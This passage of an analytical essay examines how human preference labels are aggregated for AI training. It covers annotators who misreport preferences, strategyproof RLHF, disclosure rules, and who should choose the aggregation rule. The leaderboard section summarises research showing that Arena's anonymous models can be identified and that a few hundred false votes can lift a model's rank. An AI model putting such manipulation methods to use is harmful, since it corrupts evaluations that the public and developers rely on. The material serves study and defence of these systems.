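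There is a good argument for some review of this kind, because a person comparing four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign generated millions of them. But the reviewers also considered product changes that were already under way, and participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI lists legitimacy as a limitation, because people may find it hard to interpret a process with so many automated parts.

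Revel and Pénigaud would not want such an exercise to be binding, because they think computed pictures of public opinion should help people reflect rather than make decisions for them. They also warn against using these pictures to justify decisions after the fact. OpenAI reduced that danger by publishing the data and naming requests it had turned down, so outsiders can see where the company and the participants disagreed.

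In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published a further dataset from the same exercise. Participants had also rated what a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add criteria of their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, combine these ratings to score a model's answers. Each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

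before the total is rescaled. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but only slightly. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8 points. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 8 contributes 8 points too, and nobody else had a chance to rate it. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half −10, it contributes nothing, just like one that nobody cares about.

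A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. To test both versions, they asked 982 people to rank new answers and combined the rankings with a Borda count, which averages each answer's position. The scores ordered about three quarters of the pairs of answers the same way as this combined ranking. Hitzig and colleagues do not present their scoring method as the best one, and they released the full data partly so that others could try different ways of combining it. The participants had no say in the rule OpenAI used.

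OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. Citizens' Track on AI, a civil-society campaign, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it reported on work to design community assemblies jointly. Joint design could give participants a say in how their assembly reaches decisions. Members of British Columbia's citizens' assembly chose a voting system to put to the province, which gave them more power over rules than participants had in any of these companies' exercises.

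## Can the rule behind AI training be gamed?

People with no say in the rule can still influence the result by answering dishonestly, if they know roughly how a developer will combine the answers. Annotators could misreport their preferences, and outside groups could flood a system that collects public feedback. The developer has more power than either, since it decides whose answers to collect and which ones to keep.

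### What annotators could gain by lying

In the earlier example, 55 annotators rank three answers ABC and 45 rank them BCA, and B wins under the standard method. The 55 can change this by claiming to prefer C to B. These are the Borda scores:

| Answer | Everyone honest | All 55 put C above B | 11 of the other 45 do so too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.725 | 0.45 | 0.395 |
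| C | 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.555 |

The lie doesn't change A's score, but B loses most of its wins against C, so A comes first. At least 36 of the 55 must lie for this to work. They need to know that the developer uses every label, that B is A's main rival and that C is too weak to win. The last assumption is risky because, if all 55 lie and the other 45 find out, 11 of the 45 can also put C above B, which makes C win. Those 11 prefer C to A, but C is the last choice of the 55.

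Real annotators would find this hard to organise, because each sees only some of the pairs. Someone who prefers A can't help it by lying when shown A and B, and someone shown B and C may never see A, so they can't know that a vote for C would help it. A group with a broader aim, such as making a chatbot favour one political party, has an easier task. Its members can pick the answer friendlier to that party every time, even when they think the other one is better.

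If the developer kept only majority labels, A would win anyway, and the 45 couldn't prevent it by lying because they already rank A last. But the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that other sets of preferences would give someone a reason to lie under that rule too.

### Training methods that discourage lying

A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care about how the finished model behaves. The paper assumes that each annotator's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features.

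One of their examples has two annotators and two features, such as brevity and warmth. The first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer D scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, while answer E scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. A developer who maximises total satisfaction picks D, by 1 to 0.75. But suppose the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it. D's total drops to 0.5 while E's stays at 0.75, so the developer picks E, which the first annotator prefers.

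The first annotator loses little by telling this lie because it concerns a feature they don't care about. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, one annotator lying this way can, in the worst case, leave the group with almost no benefit from the model. They also show that maximin training, which protects the least satisfied person, isn't strategyproof either.

Using the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, researchers argue that a strategyproof method, which gives annotators no incentive to misreport their preferences, must either follow one annotator or always choose between the same two options. With ten annotators, it therefore can't guarantee more than a tenth of the best possible average satisfaction.

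Their own method, the "median of maximum-likelihood estimates", tolerates a small incentive to lie in return for a better model. It has four steps:

1. Fit separate feature weights to each annotator's choices, picking the weights that make those choices most probable.
2. Calculate a margin of error around each person's weights.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across all annotators. The margins of error turn this into a range of possible medians.
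4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

Exaggerating a preference shifts a median less easily than an average. Suppose five annotators give warmth weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the average and the median are both 1. If the last annotator claims a weight of 30 instead of 3, the average jumps to 6.4 but the median stays at 1. That annotator can move the median only by claiming a weight below 1, which moves it further from 3.

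Annotators still have some incentive to lie because the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices. The upper limit on what a liar can gain halves when each annotator supplies four times as many comparisons, provided that these cover the full range of the model's possible behaviour. The proof also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of that behaviour independently, which is a strong assumption because a warmer answer often needs more words.

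The method loses accuracy in two ways. First, the median can differ from the average that the developer wants to maximise. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a bound on this loss that shrinks as the group grows, but this requires the median and the average to converge, which they don't in a lopsided population. If 55% of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 45% give it +3, the average is 0.8 and the median is −1, however many people take part.

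The second loss comes from errors in the estimated weights, and its bound grows with the number of annotators. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the bound from growing. This applies even if all the annotators want the same thing. The method therefore suits a small panel that makes many comparisons per person better than a large crowd that makes only a few each.

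Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two fully strategyproof approaches for models that choose between two answers at a time. One copies the preferences of a randomly chosen person, and the other holds a separate vote on each question. With only two answers, nobody can use a third to change the result. But a random person may have unusual views, and a separate majority vote on each question ignores how strongly people feel. They also prove that any strategyproof method is equivalent to giving each person a menu of possible models, which that person's own report can't enlarge, and using their favourite. The work assumes complete reports of people's preferences, so it leaves out the estimation errors that the median method has to handle. An and Du still list robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem in the field.

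### False votes on a public leaderboard

The theory of dishonest annotators shows what people could gain by lying, but not how often they do it. Researchers have tested manipulation on more realistic data from Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also the usual basis for reward models. The votes can also affect training, because Arena shares some of its data with developers to help them improve their models.

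Arena hides the models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers told the Arena team in August 2024 that they could identify models from their answers with very high accuracy. They then used a simulation platform supplied by the Arena team to estimate how many false votes it would take to change a ranking. In the simulation, it took more than 10,000 votes to raise a low-ranked model by one place, and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. Most of these votes had no effect, because any given model appears in only about 1% of comparisons.

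Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that far fewer votes could be enough. The formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third, just as a lie about B and C helped A. They simulated adding false votes to a record of about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models, treating 90% as past votes and the rest as honest votes arriving during the attack. A few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation a model rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by only one.

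Min and colleagues cast no false votes on the live site, so they showed that the ranking was vulnerable, not that anyone had rigged it. A real attacker would also face the defences that LMArena (2025) describes, including bot detection and a daily limit on votes from each internet address. Still, anyone can vote for free, whereas voting in the Hugo Awards or at the meeting that steel companies packed required a paid membership. Outsiders would find it harder to infiltrate a panel of annotators that a developer had recruited itself.

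Arena discards many votes. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a filter for heavily repeated prompts, which Arena strengthened in July 2025, removes about 10% of votes. Another removes votes from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, under 4% of the total. In September 2025 Arena also began discarding votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, whom it described as voting arbitrarily. These figures don't separate deliberate manipulation from carelessness or curiosity.

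### Developers who pick their best score

There is better evidence that developers have used a leaderboard's rules to their own advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once and could publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 such versions on the main leaderboard and Meta had 27, shortly before it released Llama 4.

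Choosing the highest of many scores rewards luck as well as quality. To measure this, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise. It was right, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. If 27 identical copies each had a margin of error of 21 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

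The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions; in another, they report about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena objected that these results depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which faded as new votes came in. LMArena did not deny that companies tested many versions, but said that its published policy had let every developer do so and that large companies build more models.

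New votes remove the advantage of luck, but developers can still gain by finding a version that appeals to Arena's voters. LMArena considers this useful because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument is weaker if the model on the leaderboard differs from the one the public gets, as happened with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then also added the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

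Large developers also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it. In a training experiment, they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't measure success with live voters. The experiment does show that Arena data can help a model with prompts similar to Arena's, though the gains on other tasks were limited.

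Both sides had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena has since started selling evaluations to the developers it ranks, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Singh and colleagues had recommended barring developers from withdrawing scores and limiting each developer to perhaps three versions in testing at a time. Arena chose milder changes. Under its May 2025 rules, if more than 10 versions were tested in parallel, the released model's score was labelled "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. In September, Arena extended this idea to every model tested anonymously before release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. But later rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model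 Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions and withdraw them.

Other changes address the problem that Llama 4 exposed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires developers who want a score published before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. The rules have become less specific about data sharing. In 2025 Arena promised to share all the votes behind its public ranking, but the 2026 rules mention only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform".

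Arena also changes its formula. In May 2026, for example, it began to correct for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of comparison. The correction is sensible and Arena announced it, but the company decides for itself which influences on voters count as bias.

### What a developer controls in training

Developers have even more control over their own training data, and they can change the result without anybody lying. In the example with 55 and 45 honest annotators, a developer that wants A to win can keep only majority labels or leave C out of the comparisons. It can also keep every label and recruit more of A's supporters, since A wins once they make up more than two thirds of the annotators.

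Strategyproof training doesn't protect against this. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the annotators represent the population whose preferences matter, but the developer decides whether they do. Searching for suspicious labels wouldn't help either, because every label is honest.

Each of these choices can also have an innocent explanation. Using majority labels removes careless mistakes, and C may be too poor an answer to be worth paying people to judge. The leaderboard dispute shows that companies will select among results when the rules allow it, but it isn't evidence that any company has chosen annotators or cleaning steps to get the answer it wanted. Outsiders couldn't investigate that with the finished model alone, and would also need the original labels, the answers the developer left out and details of how it recruited its annotators.

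## Who should choose the aggregation rule for AI, and by what procedure?

A developer that recruits the annotators, picks the answers they compare and cleans their labels can settle many disputes before it applies any aggregation rule. The history of voting rules suggests ways to divide that power, but it comes from elections, committees and contests, and some of its lessons don't apply well to AI training.

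### How training differs from an election

British Columbia had a list of the voters whose approval a new voting system needed, but there is no such list for a chatbot. Conitzer and colleagues start from everybody the system will affect, including people who never use it and small children, whom somebody else would have to represent. This weakens the case for choosing the rule by referendum, as New Zealand did, because a 53.9% majority settles the question only if people agree on whom to count. The EU's long dispute over how much weight each country should have is a closer parallel.

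An election also has a closing date for nominations, whereas a language model can always write another answer. Dasgupta and Maskin's remark that real elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner is based on elections with a limited number of candidates, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot's answers. Members can follow the German custom of voting on extreme proposals first only if they have a short list that they can put in order. The French Academy's problem with near copies matters more for AI, because language models produce them all the time.

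Votes in an election determine the result directly, but engineers use annotators' labels as a sample to try to predict what people would want in other cases. Halpern and colleagues describe how engineers must generalize from the answers annotators judged to new answers, from the collected prompts to new prompts, and from the annotators to everybody else. They add that a reward model can have desirable properties that the finished language model lacks. Debian's developers could rely on proofs about how their voting method treats a set of ballots, but such proofs guarantee much less about a trained model.

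Developers also apply the same scores repeatedly. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), a paper on rules for repeated decisions, points out that a fixed scoring rule gives features the same priority every time, so it could easily fail to balance competing viewpoints. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer brief answers and 40% prefer warm ones. If the scores always favour brevity, the 40% lose in every conversation, whereas the losers of an election can hope to win the next one. But repetition also allows a compromise that a single-office election doesn't, because a model can satisfy different groups at different times. The paper proposes a rule for sharing out decisions proportionally.

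Voters live under the government they elect, but paid annotators may never use the model they help to train. They also judge answers by criteria that the developer gives them, such as helpfulness. Theories of party self-interest therefore explain annotators' choices less well than politicians'. The evidence on how losing voters accept a result is also less useful here, because most people affected by a chatbot's answers never had a vote.

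Countries often keep an electoral system for decades, while a developer can change its aggregation rule with the next model. This weakens the argument for supermajority thresholds, since a bad rule does less harm if it lasts only a few months. The shorter cycle also makes it harder to choose a rule without knowing whom it will help, because the developer has seen the effects of the last one.

Users who dislike one model can try another. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up. When people who lose under a rule can leave, their acceptance of it matters less. But switching doesn't help much if rival developers use the same formula. In some cases switching isn't possible, as for a patient waiting for a kidney, who can't move to another allocation system. Conitzer and colleagues also note that a national government may want one system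 for all its citizens.

Whoever writes the options people choose from has power over the result. This matters more in AI training, where the developer's own model usually writes those options.

### Six possible choosers

Developers choose the rule now, and the case for leaving it to them is mostly practical. They know what their systems can do and can fix a mistake in the next model. OpenAI's reviewers relied on this knowledge when they refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, although many participants wanted it. The closest precedent is a parliamentary majority that writes its own electoral law, as the French Socialists did in 1985. Bachmann and colleagues object that a few people make decisions with broad effects on society, and these people usually work for a company with a stake in the result.

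Developers can reply that they compete for users every day, while governments face voters only every few years. But Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that commercial pressure pushes developers towards flattery, because people reward agreement more consistently than correction.

Developers' technical tests don't settle the matter either, because where people legitimately disagree, Berker and colleagues warn, there may be no true answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that in high-stakes settings, the choice of rule may need both good predictions and a justification from public participation or an institution.

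Legislators and regulators have the advantage of being accountable to voters, who can remove legislators and the politicians who appoint regulators. Bachmann and colleagues assume that some public regulation of AI is necessary, and suggest that regulators could represent the public in decisions too technical for most people. The US government already sets standards for the models it buys. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Vought (2025) told federal agencies to write truthfulness and ideological neutrality into their contracts for language models.

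The main objection to government involvement is that governments care what chatbots tell voters about them. The budget office's memorandum carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", a title which suggests that a government's idea of neutrality can reflect its own side of an argument. Lawfare, a legal publication, says it is unclear how the office expects a language model to determine whether an analysis is accurate. The best reply is that a legislature can regulate the procedure and let another body choose the rule. British Columbia's legislature did this when it set the terms for the citizens' assembly, although the legislature's 60% threshold then decided the outcome.

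Standards bodies already handle technical detail for governments, as CEN and CENELEC are doing for the AI Act, and they could also choose the formula for combining labels. But they can deadlock when the two sides have different interests and no test can show which is right, as in the dispute over video formats for browsers. Companies can also pack a committee, as steel makers and Microsoft's partners did. A standards body could avoid much of this by leaving the choice of rule to others and specifying only how developers report it. For example, a standard could require developers to state how often annotators disagreed and what happened to the minority's labels.

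Conitzer and colleagues argue that experts in social choice could help developers avoid naive mistakes, and that wider input would make people more willing to accept the resulting system. Several of those making this argument work in social choice themselves, but that doesn't make them wrong. The theorists in Normandy are the obvious precedent for relying on such experts, but their disagreement about what a voting rule is for is also the obvious objection. Experts can still rule out bad options and explain the rest without making the final choice.

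The EU has already given experts a bigger role than that. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, independent AI experts led the drafting of the safety rules in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). The Commission appointed these experts, and companies choose whether to sign the code.

Randomly chosen citizens have no commercial or electoral interest to protect. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic answer to questions such as how much weight each group's preferences should get, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override public input. They suggest a deliberative council advised by experts, and its members could be chosen by random draw. The closest precedent is British Columbia's assembly, whose main weakness was that members knew little about voting systems and depended heavily on the staff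 who taught them. A panel new to methods such as the Borda count would be at least as dependent. Organisers could reduce this problem by using teachers who disagree with each other and working out every option in full, which British Columbia's assembly didn't do for MMP. But they can't give a panel from one country authority over users in another.

Users could also choose for themselves. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* lists user choice as one way to handle conflicting preferences, alongside consensus and protecting the worst-off. Python's developers set a precedent when they chose the method for a vote on how their own project would be run. The strongest objection is that one user's choice can harm other people, as when the user wants help with a smear campaign. Users can still safely settle matters that affect only themselves. Many will keep the default, though, so somebody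 still has to choose it.

### Should fixed standards come first?

Kazeev and Phan argue that, whoever chooses the rule, developers should not align AI with aggregated preferences at all, because many widely held preferences are harmful or rest on mistakes. For example, they cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. A model that followed local opinion would sometimes have to endorse hitting children.

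They would start with minimum requirements that no preference can override. The model aims for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but it must stay within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. For instance, it may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If it can't help without breaking a limit, it refuses.

The argument is strongest on questions of fact. If every annotator in the sample has the same misconception, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and every other reasonable aggregation rule will rank the false answer above the true one.

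Critics say that such a floor comes from a particular culture, and that people have a democratic right to decide these standards together. Kazeev and Phan accept that the commitment to these standards comes from a tradition, but reply that each standard can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against facts, competence against results, and honesty against what the model itself represents as true. They test lawfulness by whether authorities apply rules predictably, which leaves open what to do about an unjust law. They answer the democratic objection by arguing that "aggregated preferences" are in practice those of whichever annotators a developer could afford to hire. They also want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it.

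A floor doesn't remove the need for an aggregation rule. Kazeev and Phan leave a wide range of legitimate disagreements above it, such as individualism versus collectivism or direct versus indirect communication, and want models to adapt to people on these questions. Many of the hard disputes between annotators are of this kind.

Setting the floor can even decide such a dispute. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lend money to an unreliable brother. Answer A is a blunt no, B weighs the risks, and C avoids the question. The 55 annotators rank these answers ABC, and the other 45 rank them BCA. B wins under the standard method, which uses all the labels. But if the developer removes only C, as too evasive to count as competent, A wins.

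*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting what a safety limit excludes, who set it, and whether it suppresses some groups' opinions more than others'. The case for a limit still stands, but the people who set it need the same scrutiny as those who choose the aggregation rule.

### Letting the model choose

A developer or a group of users could also leave the choice to the AI model. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested how a language model recommends one option to two people who want different things. The test covered models in use, not in training, but it shows how they combine preferences when nobody gives them a rule.

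Each case had five options, which both people had rated. In one of them, the ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total rating, but the first person would hate it. D is best for whoever is less satisfied. Choosing the highest total and choosing what is best for the less satisfied person are both reasonable rules, and the ratings can't determine which one to use.

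Du gave 2,000 cases to three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Half of the cases used invented ratings and half used real people's ratings of films. The two rules gave different results in 1,200 of the cases. Each model received every case three times, for a total of 18,000 responses: once with no mention of who should decide how to combine the preferences, once with an instruction to leave that decision to the user, and once with permission to decide.

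When the prompt didn't say who should decide, the models picked an option in 93% to 98% of the cases where the rules disagreed. When users kept the decision, GPT picked an option once in 1,200 cases and the other models never did. They nearly always explained which option each approach would favour and asked the user to choose. When users delegated the decision, all three models picked an option every time.

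The last two results mainly show that the models follow clear instructions, because the prompts told them to ask before recommending anything in one condition and to give a recommendation in the other. The first result matters more, because people who ask for a restaurant recommendation rarely think to mention aggregation rules. They will usually get an answer without learning that another reasonable rule would have produced a different one.

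Delegation also had no consistent effect on the outcome. This table shows how often each model picked the option with the highest total when the two rules disagreed, among the responses that picked an option:

| Ratings | Who decides | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Not stated | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Invented | Model | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
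| Films | Not stated | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Films | Model | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other choices favoured the less satisfied person. All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which one to use, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the differences. The models' preferences weren't entirely stable, however. When Du repeated an identical prompt, GPT changed its choice in 8% of cases, Qwen in 10% and Claude in 20%.

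Delegating the choice to a model therefore means accepting whatever tendency that model has, along with some randomness. The audit's case of two people with explicit ratings is also much simpler than a large population with conflicting values, so the results can't show how a model would choose a rule for training. But the audit does support a modest safeguard, which is to have the model set out the alternatives and ask the people affected to choose, at least when they are present and few.

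Asking also has a drawback, because many users would find the extra question tiresome. When the two people had different favourites but both rules picked the same option, GPT made a recommendation in only 1% of cases if users had kept the decision for themselves, though some other rule might have picked a different option.

### What developers have to disclose

Outsiders can't challenge a developer's aggregation rule unless they know what it is. As of late 2026, none of the most closely related disclosure duties in the EU and the United States explicitly requires a developer to state or justify how it combines conflicting preferences. Disclosure rules in other countries or technical standards may go further.

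The broadest duty is in the EU AI Act's *Annex XI*. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training methods, what a model is designed to optimise for, and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". They must also describe how they cleaned and filtered their data. A regulator could reasonably read these requirements as covering the choice between using all labels and using only the majority label. But the text contains nothing about disagreement among annotators, and a developer could report only that it used a standard loss.

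The public might not see the answer either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers provide this documentation to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, when it asks. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Code of Practice only encourages companies to consider publishing it. The code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show they comply with the law in other ways. The Commission's powers to demand information and access to models began on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to test what the annex requires.

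For the most powerful models, the code also requires companies that sign it to tell the AI Office which principles a model should follow and how it should prioritise them when they conflict. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that this probably covers only conflicts with a significant effect on large-scale risks, such as a conflict between honesty and withholding instructions for a bomb. A dispute about how blunt to be over a family loan would fall outside it. A ranking of principles also doesn't show how a company combined the opinions of the people who judged the answers.

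California requires public disclosure, but in less depth. Its 2024 law, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), makes developers of generative AI post a high-level summary of their training data, including data for fine-tuning. They must state what types of labels they used, whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. Keeping only the majority's label for each pair of answers is arguably a modification. If so, a developer would have to mention it, though perhaps only in a phrase. The law doesn't require developers to disclose the formula they use to fit the reward model.

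The law may not survive. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March a judge refused to suspend it during the case. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in support of transparency, which argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

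The American procurement memorandum requires less disclosure about training. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask what a developer did after initial training that affects the accuracy of answers, but should avoid demanding sensitive details such as the model's weights. The memorandum tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, so Lawfare's complaint that it gives those contracts a free pass is a little harsh. The memorandum will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

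A specific disclosure duty could be short. A developer would state whose judgments it collected, how it chose the answers those people compared, what it did when they disagreed, and why. It would not have to publish the model's weights or any annotator's name. Companies may object that rivals would learn from the disclosure, but that is a better argument for withholding the data than for withholding the aggregation rule.

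### A procedure, applied to the 55–45 dispute

None of the six candidates is a good choice to do everything. Developers have the knowledge but also a stake in the outcome, experts disagree about values, and citizens need somebody to explain the options. New Zealand dealt with a similar problem by dividing the work between a commission, voters and Parliament. An equivalent for AI would have a legislature set the procedure, independent experts draw up the options, and a randomly chosen panel pick the rule, which the developer would then apply. This division is an inference from the electoral cases, as are most of the steps below:

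| Step | Reason | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define whose judgments count | Recruitment can change the winner | Some people affected will be left out | Conitzer and colleagues; Bachmann and colleagues |
| Publish candidate rules and their effects on test data | People can see who tends to lose | Several extra rounds of training | Inference from trials of the new Hugo count |
| Decide before the results are known | Harder to pick a rule for its winner | The panel knows less about the consequences | Buchanan and Tullock, for constitutions; inference for AI |
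| Separate proposer from beneficiary | Whoever writes the menu can steer the choice | Slower, and outsiders need confidential data | Inference from New Zealand's commission |
| Set a higher bar for amendment | A temporary majority can't rewrite the rule | It protects mistakes too | Barbera and Jackson, for voting; inference for AI |
| Schedule a review | Models and opinions change | It reopens the argument | Inference from New Zealand's 1993 law |

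In the family loan example, the developer would first have to say whom the 100 annotators represent. If the chatbot is for adults in one country, the developer could draw them at random from that group, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies. Sample size also matters. If 55% of the population prefers A, another random sample of 100 would put A's supporters in the minority about 13% of the time, which would change the winner under majority labels from A to B. Under the standard method, which uses all the labels, A wins only if its supporters exceed two thirds, which would happen in about 1% of samples. The standard method would therefore do better on Berker and colleagues' consistency test in this case, though that doesn't make B the fairer answer.

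The experts would then publish what each rule does on a set of test prompts that doesn't include the disputed prompt. They should test finished models as well as reward models, because the two can behave differently. For answers like those in the example, they could report that using all labels gives 45 people their first choice and 55 their second, while using majority labels gives 55 their first choice and 45 their last. They should also report what happens if C is missing.

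The panel would choose before annotators saw the question about the loan. Once the labels are in, everybody knows which answer each rule would pick, so a vote on the rule would repeat the dispute. Test data would give the panel some of this knowledge, so this step conflicts with the previous one. The experts could reduce the conflict by telling the panel each group's size but not its opinions. Frequent retraining makes real ignorance impossible, but a panel that doesn't know the next thousand disputes still has less opportunity to favour a side than a developer that has already seen the answers.

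Whoever proposes the rule should not benefit from it, because a developer that wanted answer A to win could get that result by leaving answer C out of the comparison. The experts would therefore have to set rules for choosing which answers annotators compare, as well as the formula for combining the annotators' labels. The developer could object to a rule that was unsafe or unworkable, but would have to publish its reasons. If the developer pays the experts, it should not be able to dismiss them. A public body would be a safer source of money.

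Suppose the panel chose to use all labels, so that B won, and A's supporters then wanted to change the rule. On a panel of 100 people with the same opinions as the annotators, A would have 55 supporters, 12 short of the 67 votes needed for a two-thirds majority. If the panel had instead started with majority labels, B's 45 supporters could not have changed the rule even by simple majority. The higher threshold makes a difference only when the larger group opposes the existing rule. This drawback is one reason to limit how long the two-thirds requirement lasts. The requirement also needs legal force, because otherwise the developer could ignore it.

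After two years, a newly drawn panel would review the rule and could choose again by simple majority. The existing rule would stay in force until the panel replaced it, so nobody could get rid of it by delaying the review. Two years is a guess. Developers release models much more often, but a panel needs time to see how people react to a rule.

The procedure doesn't guarantee that either A or B will win, and it still depends on an earlier rule, since the legislature has to decide how the panel votes. The 55 people who wanted a blunt answer could still lose, but they could find out which rule led to that result and check that nobody had chosen it to make them lose.

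Using the full procedure for every prompt would be excessive. A panel could choose one rule for a whole class of questions, and users could settle many other questions for themselves, such as how blunt a chatbot should be. The full procedure is justified only when people must share one answer, or when a default reaches so many people that it could affect public opinion.
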